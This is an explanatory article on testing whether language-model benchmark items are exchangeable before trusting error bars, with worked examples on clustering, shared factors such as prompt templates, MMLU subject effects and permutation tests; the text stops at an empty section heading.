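# Testing whether AI evaluation items are exchangeable before trusting benchmark error bars

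## What does the error bar on a benchmark score assume?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of questions, tasks or prompts, together with a rule for scoring a model's responses. Each scored unit is called an item. Developers run a model on every item and publish the average score, which people use to rank models, to support decisions about deployment and sometimes to argue that a system is safe. Some developers add an error bar, a range that shows how far the score could move by chance, but most do not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0% of them.

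Take a benchmark of 500 items, each scored right or wrong, on which a model gets 350 right. Its score is 70%. The usual standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205,

or 2.05 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about ±4.0 points, so the developer would report 70% with a range from 66% to 74%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out both formulas for language models and recommends printing the standard error beneath every score.

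### Where independence enters the formula

Write sᵢ for the score on item i, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and s̄ for the average over all n items. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all pairs, where a covariance measures how far two scores tend to rise and fall together. So

Var(s̄) = (1/n²) × [ Σ Var(sᵢ) + Σ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) ],

with the second sum running over all ordered pairs of different items. This much is true of any 500 scores, however they came about. Two assumptions then shorten it. If every item has the same chance p of a right answer, each variance is p(1 − p) and the first sum is n·p(1 − p). If the items are also independent, so that one score carries no information about another, every covariance is zero and the second sum drops out. That leaves p(1 − p)/n. Putting the observed 0.7 in place of the unknown p and taking the square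 root gives the 2.05 points.

No one has shown by measurement that the second sum is zero. It has 500 × 499 = 249,500 terms, while the first has 500, so a correlation of just 0.002 between every pair of items would double the variance. The covariance of each pair can't be estimated from a single run, because the run gives only one observation per pair.

Statisticians call the two assumptions i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed, which means that each item is drawn separately from the same population. A set of 500 questions picked at random, each time from the whole of a large question bank, is i.i.d., but a set made by picking 100 reading passages at random and taking all five questions on each is not, because each draw brings in five items. Items that enter a benchmark together form a cluster. A model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of its questions, which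 makes the covariances within the cluster positive. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software-repair tasks come from only 12 code repositories. For such benchmarks, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which put the covariances within each cluster back into the formula.

The multiplier 1.96 also assumes that there are enough items for the average score to follow a bell curve closely. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent scores does so, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. With few items, the approximation is poor. We can judge the approximation by coverage, which is how often intervals built by a given method contain the true value. If 1,000 teams each drew their own 500 items and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of the intervals should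 contain the accuracy that all the teams were trying to estimate.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated benchmarks with independent items and known true accuracies. At 100 items, the 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The method fails when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which calculates the variance at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed score. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. For 350 out of 500, it runs from 65.8% to 73.9%, nearly the same as the CLT interval.

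A poor normal approximation is a separate problem from dependence between items. Switching to the Wilson formula doesn't fix dependence, because that formula also assumes the items are independent. Even with thousands of items and a nearly normal sampling distribution, a benchmark's error bar can be far too short if the items come in clusters.

### The population behind the items

The derivation did not explain where p, the chance of a right answer, comes from. Miller treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions, the item population. The observed 70% estimates the model's average score over that whole population, and Miller takes this average to reflect the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

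Two kinds of chance then affect the score. The draw could have produced harder or easier questions, and the model could have answered the same questions differently, because language models usually generate text by random sampling. Write pᵢ for the chance that the model gets item i right on a fresh run, so that p is the average of the pᵢ over the item population. For right-or-wrong scoring, Miller's split of the variance becomes

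p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variance from differences between items data noise and the variance from randomness in the model's answers prediction noise. Suppose the model always solves 300 of the 500 items, never solves 100, and solves the remaining 100 half the time, and that the item population has the same proportions. The average score is 70%, and the per-item variance of 0.21 is the sum of 0.16 data noise and 0.05 prediction noise. A single run cannot reveal this split, because many other splits could also produce 350 right answers.

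### Three targets for one score

How much of the 0.21 belongs in the error bar depends on what the score is meant to measure, which determines what someone repeating the evaluation would sample anew. The table uses the split just described. Its last column is for a deterministic model, one that gives the same answer every time, with the same 350 items right.

| What the score should tell | What a repetition would redraw | Standard error | Standard error, deterministic model |
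|---|---|---|---|
| How the model did on exactly these items | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| How it would do on average over new runs of the same items | The answers | 1.0 points | 0 |
| How it would do on new items of the same kind | The items and the answers | 2.05 points | 2.05 points |

When a deterministic model is scored on a fixed benchmark, its score on those items has no sampling error. If it gets 70% of them right, that figure is exact and the standard error is zero. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) makes the same argument about a data set that covers all 50 US states. The data give the exact difference in an average between two groups of those states, so the standard error should be zero. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) considers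 a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every repetition scores 50%, but on 500 items the usual formula would report a standard error of 2.24 percentage points.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. They then examined the effect of pooling each model's 495 results as if they came from 495 independent items. For the median model, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, because pooling counted five answers to one problem as five separate problems. For a claim about the same 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as it should be. On average across the models, 79.7% of problems had the same result on all five runs, so most of the spread came from lasting differences in difficulty, which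 would not add noise to a rerun on the same problems.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The plain formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions even when there is only weak evidence that one would beat the other on similar questions.

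It is debatable which target people have in mind. Ye applies the fixed-item reading to reports on a published benchmark and to comparisons of two models on the same problems. Wang would limit it to cases where the particular questions matter in themselves, such as a driving-theory test with a public question list or a set of important open problems. In Wang's example, two deterministic models answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The second certainly did better on those questions. But the number correct would vary with a standard deviation of five from one draw of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of two is very weak evidence about other questions. Most claims made from benchmark scores extend beyond the questions tested, so the target is usually new items and the concern is the draw of the items.

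Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, distinguishes between generalising from a benchmark score to more items of the same kind and generalising to an ability such as reasoning. A narrower error bar helps only with the first. If the coding problems in a benchmark came from a tutorial site that the model had memorised, a precise score on more problems from that site would still be a poor measure of coding ability.

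### From an assumed draw to a question about data

The formula applies to new items only if the benchmark's items were drawn at random, and benchmark builders seldom do this. Bean and colleagues accept that a benchmark's items are "effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set", but only 17.1% of the papers they reviewed used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% used only data that were easy to get. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems on LeetCode, and they describe treating their figures as estimates for a wider population of problems as an idealisation.

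*Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) objected to this habit in criminology. It argues that a researcher with a convenient data set often invents a population, defined only by the fact that the data could pass for a random sample from it, and that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". The ±4.0 points on a benchmark score can still be the right width if the items behave like separate random draws from one population, but somebody has to give a reason for thinking that they do. A documented sampling procedure would be such a reason. Without one, the obvious place to look for evidence is the scores themselves.

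A sequence of scores is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint probability distribution. For the 500 items, this means that 350 right answers followed by 150 wrong ones is exactly as probable as any other arrangement of the same 350 and 150. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, so if right answers in a benchmark file bunch together far more than expected by chance, that is evidence against the i.i.d. assumption. A permutation test checks for this by shuffling the order many times and comparing the bunching in the original order with the bunching in the shuffled ones.

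Independent and identically distributed scores are exchangeable, but exchangeable scores aren't necessarily independent. If we shuffle the 500 scores we already have and read them one by one, the sequence is exchangeable, but the first 499 scores determine the last one, and the average is always 70%.

Such a test can also fail to reject a false assumption. Its power is the probability that it rejects the assumption when it is false in a given way. For example, if 1,000 benchmarks were each made of 100 five-question passages and a test rejected the assumption for 300 of them, its power against that kind of clustering would be 30%. Berk and Freedman show that power can be low when the error bar is badly wrong. They simulated a probation officer who cites an offender with probability 0.50 if the previous case ended in a citation and 0.10 if it did not. For 100 cases and 17 citations, the usual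 formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value is 0.058, about 50% larger. Neighbouring cases have a correlation of about 0.40, which a suitable test would detect. In a second simulation, the officer refers back to one of the last four cases, chosen at random. The correct standard error rises to 0.062, but the correlation between neighbours falls to about 0.12, and Berk and Freedman think a researcher who did not already know the mechanism would be unlikely to find it.

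A benchmark developer with 500 scores and no record of how the items were chosen is in much the same position as that researcher. Can the developer tell from the scores alone whether the assumption behind the ±4.0 points holds?

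## If the items are exchangeable, is the error bar right?

The ±4.0-point error bar could be far too narrow even if the developer knew that the 500 scores were exchangeable. Suppose the developer tosses a coin to choose between two prompt templates (the fixed wording that surrounds every question), then draws 500 items independently at random and uses the chosen template for all of them. The model would answer 74.6% of the item population correctly with template A and 65.4% with template B.

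The probability of any particular list of results with k right answers is then

½ × 0.746ᵏ × 0.254⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ + ½ × 0.654ᵏ × 0.346⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

The probability of a list of scores depends on the number of right answers but not on their positions, so every reordering of the list is equally probable and the scores are exchangeable. They aren't independent, though. Many right answers among the first 100 items make it more likely that the coin toss selected template A, and therefore that the model will do well on the other 400. If many developers repeated the whole procedure, including the coin toss, their average score would be 70%, but only about 39% of their 95% intervals would contain 70%.

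### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that every infinite exchangeable sequence has the structure of this example. In the notation of Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, an exchangeable distribution R can always be written as

R = ∫ Q^∞ μ(dQ).

Here Q is a distribution for a single score, Q^∞ is the distribution of an infinite sequence of independent draws from Q, and μ is a distribution over the possible Qs. We can therefore produce any infinite exchangeable sequence by drawing one Q from μ and then drawing every score independently from that Q. In the template example, μ gives probability one half to each of two Qs.

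*Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) quotes an equivalent version by the probabilist David Aldous that is easier to picture. Each score is sᵢ = f(A, Bᵢ), where A is a single random number common to the whole sequence and Bᵢ is an independent random number for item i. Anything that acts as A is a shared factor, because it moves the scores of all items together. The scores are i.i.d. only if A has no effect on them.

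The theorem applies to sequences that could continue forever and stay exchangeable. Miller's infinite super-population of questions meets this condition, but a real question bank is finite. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) restates an approximate version for finite banks by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. If a bank holds N exchangeable scores that can take c different values, the distribution of any k of them lies within 2ck/N of a mixture of i.i.d. distributions. For 500 right-or-wrong scores from a bank of 50,000, the bound is 2 × 2 × 500 / 50,000 = 0.04, so the probability of any event differs by at most four percentage points between the two distributions. If the 500 scores are the whole bank, the bound is 4, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

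### How a shared factor changes the variance

The variance of a score, as the previous section set out, is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². Exchangeability makes all the variances equal, since any item could swap places with any other, and it makes all the covariances equal for the same reason. Write σ² for the common variance and ρ for the common correlation, so that each covariance is ρσ². Then

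Var(s̄) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The usual formula is the special case where ρ = 0. The multiplier 1 + (n − 1)ρ is the design effect when the whole benchmark is one cluster. A later section applies it to smaller clusters.

The size of ρ depends on how strongly the shared factor affects accuracy. With the template fixed, the scores are independent, so they covary only because the template raises or lowers the expected score on every item at once. The covariance of any two scores is therefore the variance of the model's accuracy across templates. Here the accuracy is 4.58 points above or below 70%, with equal probability, so the covariance is 0.0458² = 0.0021. Dividing by σ² = 0.21 gives ρ = 0.01.

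This correlation looks negligible, but the multiplier is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99. The standard error rises from 2.05 points to

√(0.21 / 500 × 5.99) = 0.0502,

or about 5.0 points, and a correct 95% interval would be about ±9.8 points instead of ±4.0.

More items would help very little. The same variance can be rearranged as

Var(s̄) = σ²(1 − ρ)/n + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as the benchmark grows, but the second doesn't depend on n, so the standard error can't fall below σ√ρ. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for a model with an expected score of 70%.

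| Correlation between any two items | 500 items | 5,000 items | Limit with endless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 2.90 | 2.15 | 2.05 |
| 0.01 | 5.02 | 4.63 | 4.58 |
| 0.05 | 10.44 | 10.27 | 10.25 |

With ρ = 0.01, using ten times as many items reduces the true standard error by less than half a point. The usual formula would give a drop from 2.05 to 0.65 points, so the error bar on the larger benchmark would be about a seventh of the correct length.

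Gottschling and Caprio (2026), in *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables*, show that the average of many exchangeable scores is unlikely to fall far outside the range between the lowest and highest accuracy that the shared factor allows. With 5,000 items, the chance of scoring more than two points above template A's 74.6% is at most 1.8%. But the average need not be near the middle of that range, and in the template example a large benchmark almost never produces a score near 70%.

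### Whether the shared factor belongs in the error bar

The developer's error bar of ±4.0 points is still correct when the template is fixed. With template A, the scores are i.i.d., so about 95% of the intervals contain 74.6%, and the same is true of template B and 65.4%. A company that will deploy the model only with template A therefore has the error bar it needs. A reader who takes the score to describe the model regardless of the wording around the question needs an error bar that also covers the choice of template, because a repetition would then redraw the template as well as the items and the answers.

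Items can share factors other than templates. A benchmark usually has one answer-extraction rule, the code that finds the final answer in a model's response. If the rule looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter, a model that often writes "so it must be (B)" loses credit throughout the benchmark, even though another team's rule might have accepted those responses. A single author can have a similar effect. Someone who likes trick questions may write 500 of them, where a different author would have written 500 easier questions.

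In each of these cases, the run contains 500 items but only one draw of the shared factor. We can't estimate how much scores vary between templates from results that all used the same template, just as we can't estimate how much people's heights vary by measuring one person 500 times. The developer has to rerun the benchmark with other templates, extraction rules or questions by other authors.

Testing the order of the scores is no substitute, because it does not reveal a shared factor. *Scalable and Efficient Hypothesis Testing with Random Forests* (2019) notes that permutation tests can remain valid for correlated data as long as the dependence is the same for every pair. Scores with a shared factor can therefore still be exchangeable, and a valid test then rejects no more often than its stated error rate. A later section proves this limit.

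### Exchangeable items with a bar that is too long

A shared factor can only make correlations positive, but finite exchangeable sequences can also have negative ones. The usual case is drawing without replacement. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists it beside i.i.d. sampling as one of the standard ways exchangeable data arise. The probability of drawing question 17 and then question 203 from a bank of N questions is 1/N × 1/(N − 1), the same as for the opposite order. The draws aren't independent, because each easy question drawn leaves fewer easy ones in the bank.

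For a deterministic model, the correlation between two draws is −1/(N − 1). Putting this into the variance formula gives

Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

If the 500 items come from a bank of 2,000 and the target is the model's average over that bank, the standard error is 1.78 points instead of 2.05. If the bank has only 500 items, the benchmark uses them all and the standard error is zero.

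In a related example from Vovk, 1,000 coin tosses give exactly 500 heads. This is some evidence that the tosses are not i.i.d., because no coin, fair or biased, would do this with a probability above 2.52%, but the tosses may still be exchangeable. A benchmark could have the same property if its developer ran a reference model on a large pool of questions, kept 250 that it solved and 250 that it failed, and put them in random order. If the reference model is deterministic, it will score exactly 50% on every benchmark built this way, so the true standard error of its score is zero, as in Ye's example.

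For 500 scores with an expected average of 70%, the standard error can therefore lie anywhere from zero to 45.8 points, whether or not the scores are exchangeable. It is zero when the number of right answers is always 350, and 45.8 points when one shared factor makes the answers either all right or all wrong.

### Independent items of unequal difficulty

Items can also fail to be exchangeable without making the error bar too short. Suppose the benchmark is fixed and the model gets item i right with probability pᵢ, independently of the other items. Some items are easier than others, so the results aren't identically distributed and therefore aren't exchangeable. For example, if the model always solves item 1 and never solves item 2, then "right, wrong" has probability one and "wrong, right" has probability zero.

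Because the results are independent, the covariances vanish and the variance of the score is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n². To compare this with the usual formula, write p̄ for the average of the pᵢ. The sum of the squares pᵢ² equals np̄² plus the sum of the squared deviations from p̄, so

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The first term on the right gives the usual formula. The second is never positive, so differences in difficulty can only reduce the variance. For the previous section's model, which always solves 300 items, never solves 100 and solves the rest half the time, np̄(1 − p̄) is 105 and the squared deviations add up to 80. That leaves a variance of 25, so the standard error is √25 / 500, or 1.0 point, as in the earlier table.

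This can also happen when the questions are new. A developer might take 100 new questions from each of five subjects every time, with the model's accuracy at 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% in the five subjects. The true standard error for new questions is then 1.95 points, slightly less than 2.05, because the fixed quotas remove the chance of drawing too many questions from an easy subject. If the file lists the subjects from easiest to hardest, right answers will be concentrated near the top and a permutation test will almost certainly reject exchangeability, but widening the error bar in response would be a mistake.

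Items can also differ in difficulty without violating the i.i.d. assumption. If each item is drawn independently at random from a population of easy and hard questions, every draw has the same chance of being easy, so the scores are identically distributed. They stop being identically distributed only if the difficulties, or the number of questions from each subject, are fixed across repetitions.

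### What a random shuffle changes

Exchangeability does not guarantee a correct error bar, because shuffling a benchmark makes its items exchangeable without correcting the error bar. Vovk remarks that "exchangeability is easy to achieve in practice", since a random permutation of the data is enough, but that the result may still be very far from i.i.d.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 reading passages with five questions each, and that scores on two questions have a correlation of 0.3 if they share a passage and are independent otherwise. In file order, the scores aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring items usually share a passage and distant ones never do. Each item is correlated with four others, so the variance of the benchmark score is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what the usual formula gives, and the true standard error is 3.0 points.

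Now the developer shuffles the 500 items. Any two positions in the new order have a 4 in 499 chance of holding questions on the same passage, so the correlation between their scores is 0.3 × 4/499, or about 0.0024. This correlation is the same for every pair, and the scores are exchangeable. The formula for exchangeable scores gives a multiplier of 1 + 499 × 0.0024, which is again 2.2, because the shuffle spreads the same total covariance evenly over all the pairs. The score is unchanged, the true standard error is still 3.0 points, and the ±4.0 interval is still too short, but a permutation test on the new order can no longer detect the dependence between items.

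Conversely, the error bar can be right even when the scores are not exchangeable in file order. A developer can draw 500 items independently from the item population, get a correct error bar, and then sort the file from easy to hard. Sorting makes the scores non-exchangeable in that order but doesn't change the average or its standard error.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe exchangeability in a way that explains both cases. If we know which values occurred but not where, the order of an exchangeable sequence is a random shuffle of those values. Exchangeability is therefore a claim about the order of the scores, given their values. The standard error describes how much the average would vary between repetitions, and the average depends only on which scores occur, not on their order. We can learn about the error bar from the order only if we have some further reason to think the order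 reflects how the items were collected, for example that the author typed in the questions passage by passage.

### Subjects as shared factors in MMLU

How large can shared factors be in a real benchmark? Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, estimated this for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law. They start from de Finetti's theorem and split the error of a score into two parts:

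score − long-run average = (score − accuracy given the shared factor) + (accuracy given the shared factor − long-run average).

The first part is ordinary sampling fluctuation, which shrinks with more items. The second is the shared fluctuation, which has to be estimated or bounded separately.

Lin and colleagues model MMLU's 14,042 questions as exchangeable only within a subject, and whole subjects as exchangeable within each of four domains: STEM, humanities, social science and other. Each subject has its own accuracy, a factor shared by all its questions. They estimate the AI model's average accuracy across subjects, weighting every subject equally, and the interval has to allow for the fact that MMLU could have included other subjects of the same kind.

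They ran six small open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model five worked examples before each question and took the option letter with the highest probability as its answer. Accuracy varied widely by subject. Gemma 3 4B, for example, scored 26.5% in its worst subject and 87.2% in its best.

To check that these differences were more than noise, Lin and colleagues randomly split each subject's questions in half and, within each domain, correlated the subject accuracies from the two halves. The average correlation over 500 splits ranged from 0.66, for Qwen3 0.6B in STEM, to 0.95, for Gemma 3 4B in the humanities, so subjects that were hard for a model in one half tended to be hard in the other. Lin and colleagues say these diagnostics are not formal tests of their exchangeability assumption. The positive correlations don't prove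 their model, although strong negative ones would have been evidence against it.

The table shows 95% half-widths in percentage points. The last column is a simpler calculation from the published spread of subject accuracies. It treats the 57 accuracies as independent draws from one population of subjects and multiplies their standard error by 1.96.

| Model | Average over subjects | Half-width, i.i.d. questions | Half-width, Lin and colleagues' model | Half-width, 57 independent subjects |
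|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.82 | 3.29 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.83 | 4.79 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.82 | 5.20 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.82 | 4.01 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.75 | 5.26 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.72 | 4.70 | 3.2 |

Lin and colleagues' intervals are four to seven times as wide as the i.i.d. ones, but dependence accounts for only part of that. Their half-widths come from an inequality that guarantees at least 95% coverage, which usually makes intervals wider than necessary. The inequality multiplies its measure of spread by √(2 ln 40), about 2.72, where the usual formula multiplies the standard error by 1.96. It also replaces the variance with an upper limit that is exact only when accuracy is 50%. On the 500-item example with no dependence at all, it would give ±6.1 points instead of ±4.0. The simpler calculation avoids this inflation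 and gives intervals three to five times as wide as the i.i.d. ones, which is a better estimate of how much the differences between subjects widen the intervals.

Lin and colleagues' intervals also leave out some uncertainty. They estimated the spread of accuracies from the few subjects in each domain but didn't widen the intervals to allow for error in that estimate. They held the four domains fixed because four are too few to show how domains vary. Each model's results came from a single evaluation setup, so the intervals don't cover changes to the template or the rule for extracting answers.

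It matters more whether the subjects should count as a sample at all. High split-half correlations show that a model is better at some subjects than at others, which would be equally true if every repetition used the same 57 subjects. If the subjects are fixed in this way, they are like the five fixed quotas above, and the differences between them make the true interval for the overall percentage correct slightly narrower than the i.i.d. one. For Qwen3 8B, the half-width is just under 0.72 points if the subjects are fixed, and 3 to 5 points if they stand for academic subjects in general. No analysis of the scores can decide between these half-widths, because the choice depends on whether the score is meant to measure performance on these 57 subjects or on academic subjects in general.

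### When the shared factor cancels

Practitioners who can run only some of a benchmark's questions often estimate the full score from a random subset, and they don't need to know the size of the shared factor to do so. Suppose they pick n of MMLU's N = 14,042 questions at random. The error is the subset average minus the full average. In that difference, each chosen question has a weight of 1/n − 1/N and each of the others has a weight of −1/N, so the weights add up to zero. Anything that raises the expected score on every question by the same amount raises both averages equally and cancels out.

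Lin and colleagues use this to prove that, with 95% probability, the subset average lies within

√[(N − n)/(2nN) × ln 40]

of the full one. For 5,000 questions, or 35.6% of the benchmark, this is 1.54 percentage points, whichever model the practitioner runs. When they drew random subsets of that size from the six models' actual results, 95% of the errors were below 1.06 points on average across the models, and below 1.11 for the worst model. With 1,000 questions the guarantee is 4.14 points and the average 95% error was 2.86. The formula for drawing without replacement gives almost the same answer as these experiments: for a model with 60% accuracy and 5,000 questions, its 95% half-width is 1.09 points.

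The guarantee works because the practitioner draws the subset at random. A random subset of the 14,042 questions estimates the full MMLU score with a known margin of error, no matter who wrote the questions or how they depend on one another. The margin covers only the difference between the subset score and the full MMLU score. A practitioner who wants to know how the model would do on subjects outside MMLU still has to add the uncertainty from the choice of subjects, which would remain even after running all 14,042 questions.

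## How does a permutation test of exchangeability work?

Suppose a model's scores on a twelve-item benchmark, in file order, are 111110010000. Five of the six right answers come at the start. If the scores are exchangeable, every order of six ones and six zeros is equally likely, and a permutation test works out how many of those orders are at least as bunched as the one in the file.

1. Before looking at the scores, choose a statistic T. This is a number computed from the whole sequence that tends to be large when the sequence departs from exchangeability in the way you suspect.
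2. Compute T for the original order.
3. Reorder the scores and compute T again.
4. Repeat step 3 for every possible order, or for many random ones.
5. Find the fraction of orders, counting the original, for which T is at least as large as it was originally. This fraction is the p-value.

Angelopoulos and colleagues write the exact version, which uses all n! reorderings of n scores, as

p = (number of reorderings with T ≥ the original T) / n!

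A small p-value is evidence against exchangeability. A test at the 5% level rejects exchangeability when p is 0.05 or less.

### Twelve scores by hand

A run is an unbroken stretch of equal scores. The sequence above has four runs: 11111, 00, 1 and 0000. Bunching produces fewer runs, so T is the negative of the number of runs, which makes T larger when scores are more bunched.

There are 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 distinct arrangements of six ones and six zeros, and each corresponds to the same number of reorderings, so it is enough to count arrangements. Only two have two runs, all the ones followed by all the zeros or the reverse. For three runs, one symbol forms a single run in the middle and the other splits into two parts around it. Six symbols split into two non-empty parts in five ways, which gives 2 × 5 = 10 arrangements. For four runs, both symbols split in two and either can come first,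 which gives 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. So 62 arrangements have four runs or fewer, and

p = 62/924 = 0.067.

The test does not reject exchangeability at the 5% level. Three runs would have led to rejection, with p = 12/924 = 0.013. No p-value between 0.013 and 0.067 is possible, so on twelve scores like these the test wrongly rejects exchangeable data only 1.3% of the time, not 5%. The 0.067 is the probability of seeing at most four runs if the scores are exchangeable, not the probability that they are exchangeable.

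### Random shuffles and the proof

A model that gets 350 of 500 items right could have done so in more than 10¹³¹ arrangements, too many to list. The usual solution is to draw B random shuffles and compute

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T ≥ the original T) / (B + 1).

If 66 of 999 shuffles of the twelve scores had four runs or fewer, p would be 67/1,000 = 0.067. The p-value varies slightly with the shuffles drawn. Its standard deviation here is about 0.008, and using more shuffles would reduce it.

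The p-value is valid if, for exchangeable scores, it is at most α with probability at most α, whatever α we choose. To prove this, call the original statistic T₀ and the shuffled ones T₁ to T_B. As the previous section explained, the order of an exchangeable sequence is itself a random shuffle of its values. T₀ therefore arises in the same way as each of the others, from a random shuffle of the same scores. If no two of the B + 1 numbers are equal, T₀ is equally likely to be the largest, the second largest or any other rank. When it is the r-th largest, r − 1 shuffles exceed it and the formula gives p = r/(B + 1). So

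P(p ≤ k/(B + 1)) = k/(B + 1) for k = 1, 2, …, B + 1.

If some of the numbers are equal, breaking the ties at random would make the rank uniform again. The formula instead treats every number tied with the original as more extreme. This can only make p larger, so ties cannot make a small p-value more likely.

For the exact version, we can count the orders whose p-value is at most α. Among these, the order with the smallest T has a p-value at least as large as their share of all n! orders, because each of them has a T at least that large. That p-value is at most α, so the share is too. An exchangeable sequence is equally likely to be in any of the n! orders, so the probability that its p-value is at most α is itself at most α.

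Neither proof assumes a large number of items or a particular distribution of scores, such as a bell curve. Both require the analyst to choose T without looking at the order of the scores, and both apply only to a single test run after all the scores are in. A later section covers testing while scores are still arriving.

The proof also shows why the formula adds ones, which count the original order as one of the shuffles. Without them, a test with 99 shuffles would give p = 0 whenever the original order had a larger statistic than every shuffle, which happens once in 100 times with exchangeable data. A test at the 0.001 level would then reject ten times too often. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, leaving the ones out and treating the result as an estimate of the exact p-value was common in the late twentieth century, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 how badly this can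 inflate the error rate.

### Which statistic to choose

The test is valid for any function T of the sequence, but it may be useless. If T is the average score, every shuffle gives the same value as the original sequence, so p is always 1. To be useful, T must depend on the order, and it should be sensitive to the kind of departure from exchangeability that the developer has reason to expect.

The lag-1 correlation, between each score and the next, measures much the same thing as the number of runs. The largest cumulative deviation is the biggest gap between the number of right answers so far and the number expected at the overall accuracy. In the example, the model has five right after five items, where an even spread would give 2.5. The variance between blocks measures how much accuracy differs between equal stretches of the file. The table applies all four statistics to the twelve scores.

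| Statistic | Value for 111110010000 | Arrangements at least as extreme | p-value | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 4 | 62 | 0.067 | Neighbouring items with similar scores |
| Lag-1 correlation | 0.42 | 62 | 0.067 | Neighbouring items with similar scores |
| Largest cumulative deviation | 2.5 | 24 | 0.026 | A change part-way through the file |
| Variance between three blocks of four | Block totals 4, 2 and 0 | 36 | 0.039 | Stretches of different difficulty |

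The differences matter more on a longer file. Suppose a model gets 80% of the first 250 items right and 60% of the last 250, perhaps because a second author took over halfway. The cumulative deviation then reaches about 25 items, while in shuffled files it passes 14 only about 5% of the time. The expected lag-1 correlation is only 0.048, and its standard deviation across shuffles is 0.045, so a test based on neighbouring items would usually miss this change, while one based on the cumulative deviation would almost always detect it.

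Now suppose accuracy alternates between 80% and 60% every 25 items. The cumulative deviation should rise by only 2.5 items before the next stretch cancels it, which is far too little to notice. If the developer cuts the file into blocks of 25, the variance between blocks will be about twice what shuffling produces. That works only if the cuts fall near the real boundaries, because a block that straddles two stretches averages them out. When the developer knows which items belong together, using those groups is better than guessing at blocks. A later section shows a test that uses known groups.

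### The cost of trying several statistics

Two of the three p-values in the table reject exchangeability at the 5% level. A developer who computed all three and reported only the smallest would mislead readers. Of the 924 arrangements, 12 give a p-value of 0.05 or less for runs, 24 for cumulative deviation and 36 for blocks. These groups overlap and together contain 54 arrangements. The developer would therefore reject exchangeable data 5.8% of the time, although each test alone does so less than 4% of the time.

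The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Here it gives 3 × 0.026 = 0.078. This is safe but often too cautious, because it ignores the overlap between the tests.

A permutation test can account for the overlap. The developer uses the smallest of the three p-values as the statistic and recomputes it for every arrangement. Thirty of the 924 arrangements have a smallest p-value of 0.026 or less, so the combined p-value is 30/924 = 0.032. The proof above covers this test too, because the smallest of the three p-values is a single function of the sequence. The developer must still choose the three statistics in advance.

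### NIST's battery for random-number sources

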